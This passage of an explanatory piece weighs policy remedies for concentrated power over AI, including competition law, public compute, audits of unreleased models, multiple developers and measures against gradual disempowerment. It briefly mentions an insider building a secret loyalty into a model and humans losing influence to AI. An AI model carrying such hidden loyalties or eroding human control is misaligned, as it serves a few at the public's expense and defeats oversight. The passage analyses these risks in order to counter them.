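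Competition rules can give customers alternatives. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* lists EU laws that already help, including the Digital Markets Act, and argues that a competing product is not enough if people cannot switch to it in practice. The rules also give regulators influence over which companies grow, and companies with enough political influence may sway those decisions in their own favor. More competition could also speed up gradual disempowerment, because a company under competitive pressure has more reason to replace its staff with AI.

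**Public compute** would give governments and citizens AI that does not depend on a few companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for balancing power over AI, compares it with public utilities. Matching the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $95 billion at Huang's price of $50 billion a gigawatt. Officials would decide who could use it, and if it made a profit, the state would gain another source of income that did not depend on its citizens. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in several democracies, which would at least divide control among governments.

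Limits on secret internal use of AI models would stop a few executives or officials from being the only people with access to the best ones. Developers might have to tell auditors what their unreleased models can do, give trusted outsiders access and protect employees who report abuses. The objection is that wider access makes theft and misuse more likely, including help with biological weapons. Strict security slows the spread of AI, which concentrates power somewhat, but it also makes it harder for an insider to build a secret loyalty into a model. 80,000 Hours expects security to reduce the concentration of power overall. Auditors would also need oversight, because they would gain sensitive knowledge and the power to delay a company's products.

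**Several competing developers** could check each other's models and offer governments an alternative. *The Digital Gorilla* favours a mix of open-source, public and private development. Drago and Laine expect several leading developers anyway, partly because they think slow progress in robotics will keep one company from getting far ahead. But competitors may neglect safety to release models sooner, and more developers means more places where someone could misuse a dangerous model. Keeping several developers in business may also require a regulator to block mergers or share out scarce chips, which would give that regulator great power over the industry.

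Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse could happen even with many suppliers at every layer, so they also need remedies outside the supply chain. Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people economically useful and stronger democratic institutions. Norway's example suggests building those institutions before AI revenue arrives. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, so that governments could notice early if humans were losing influence. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
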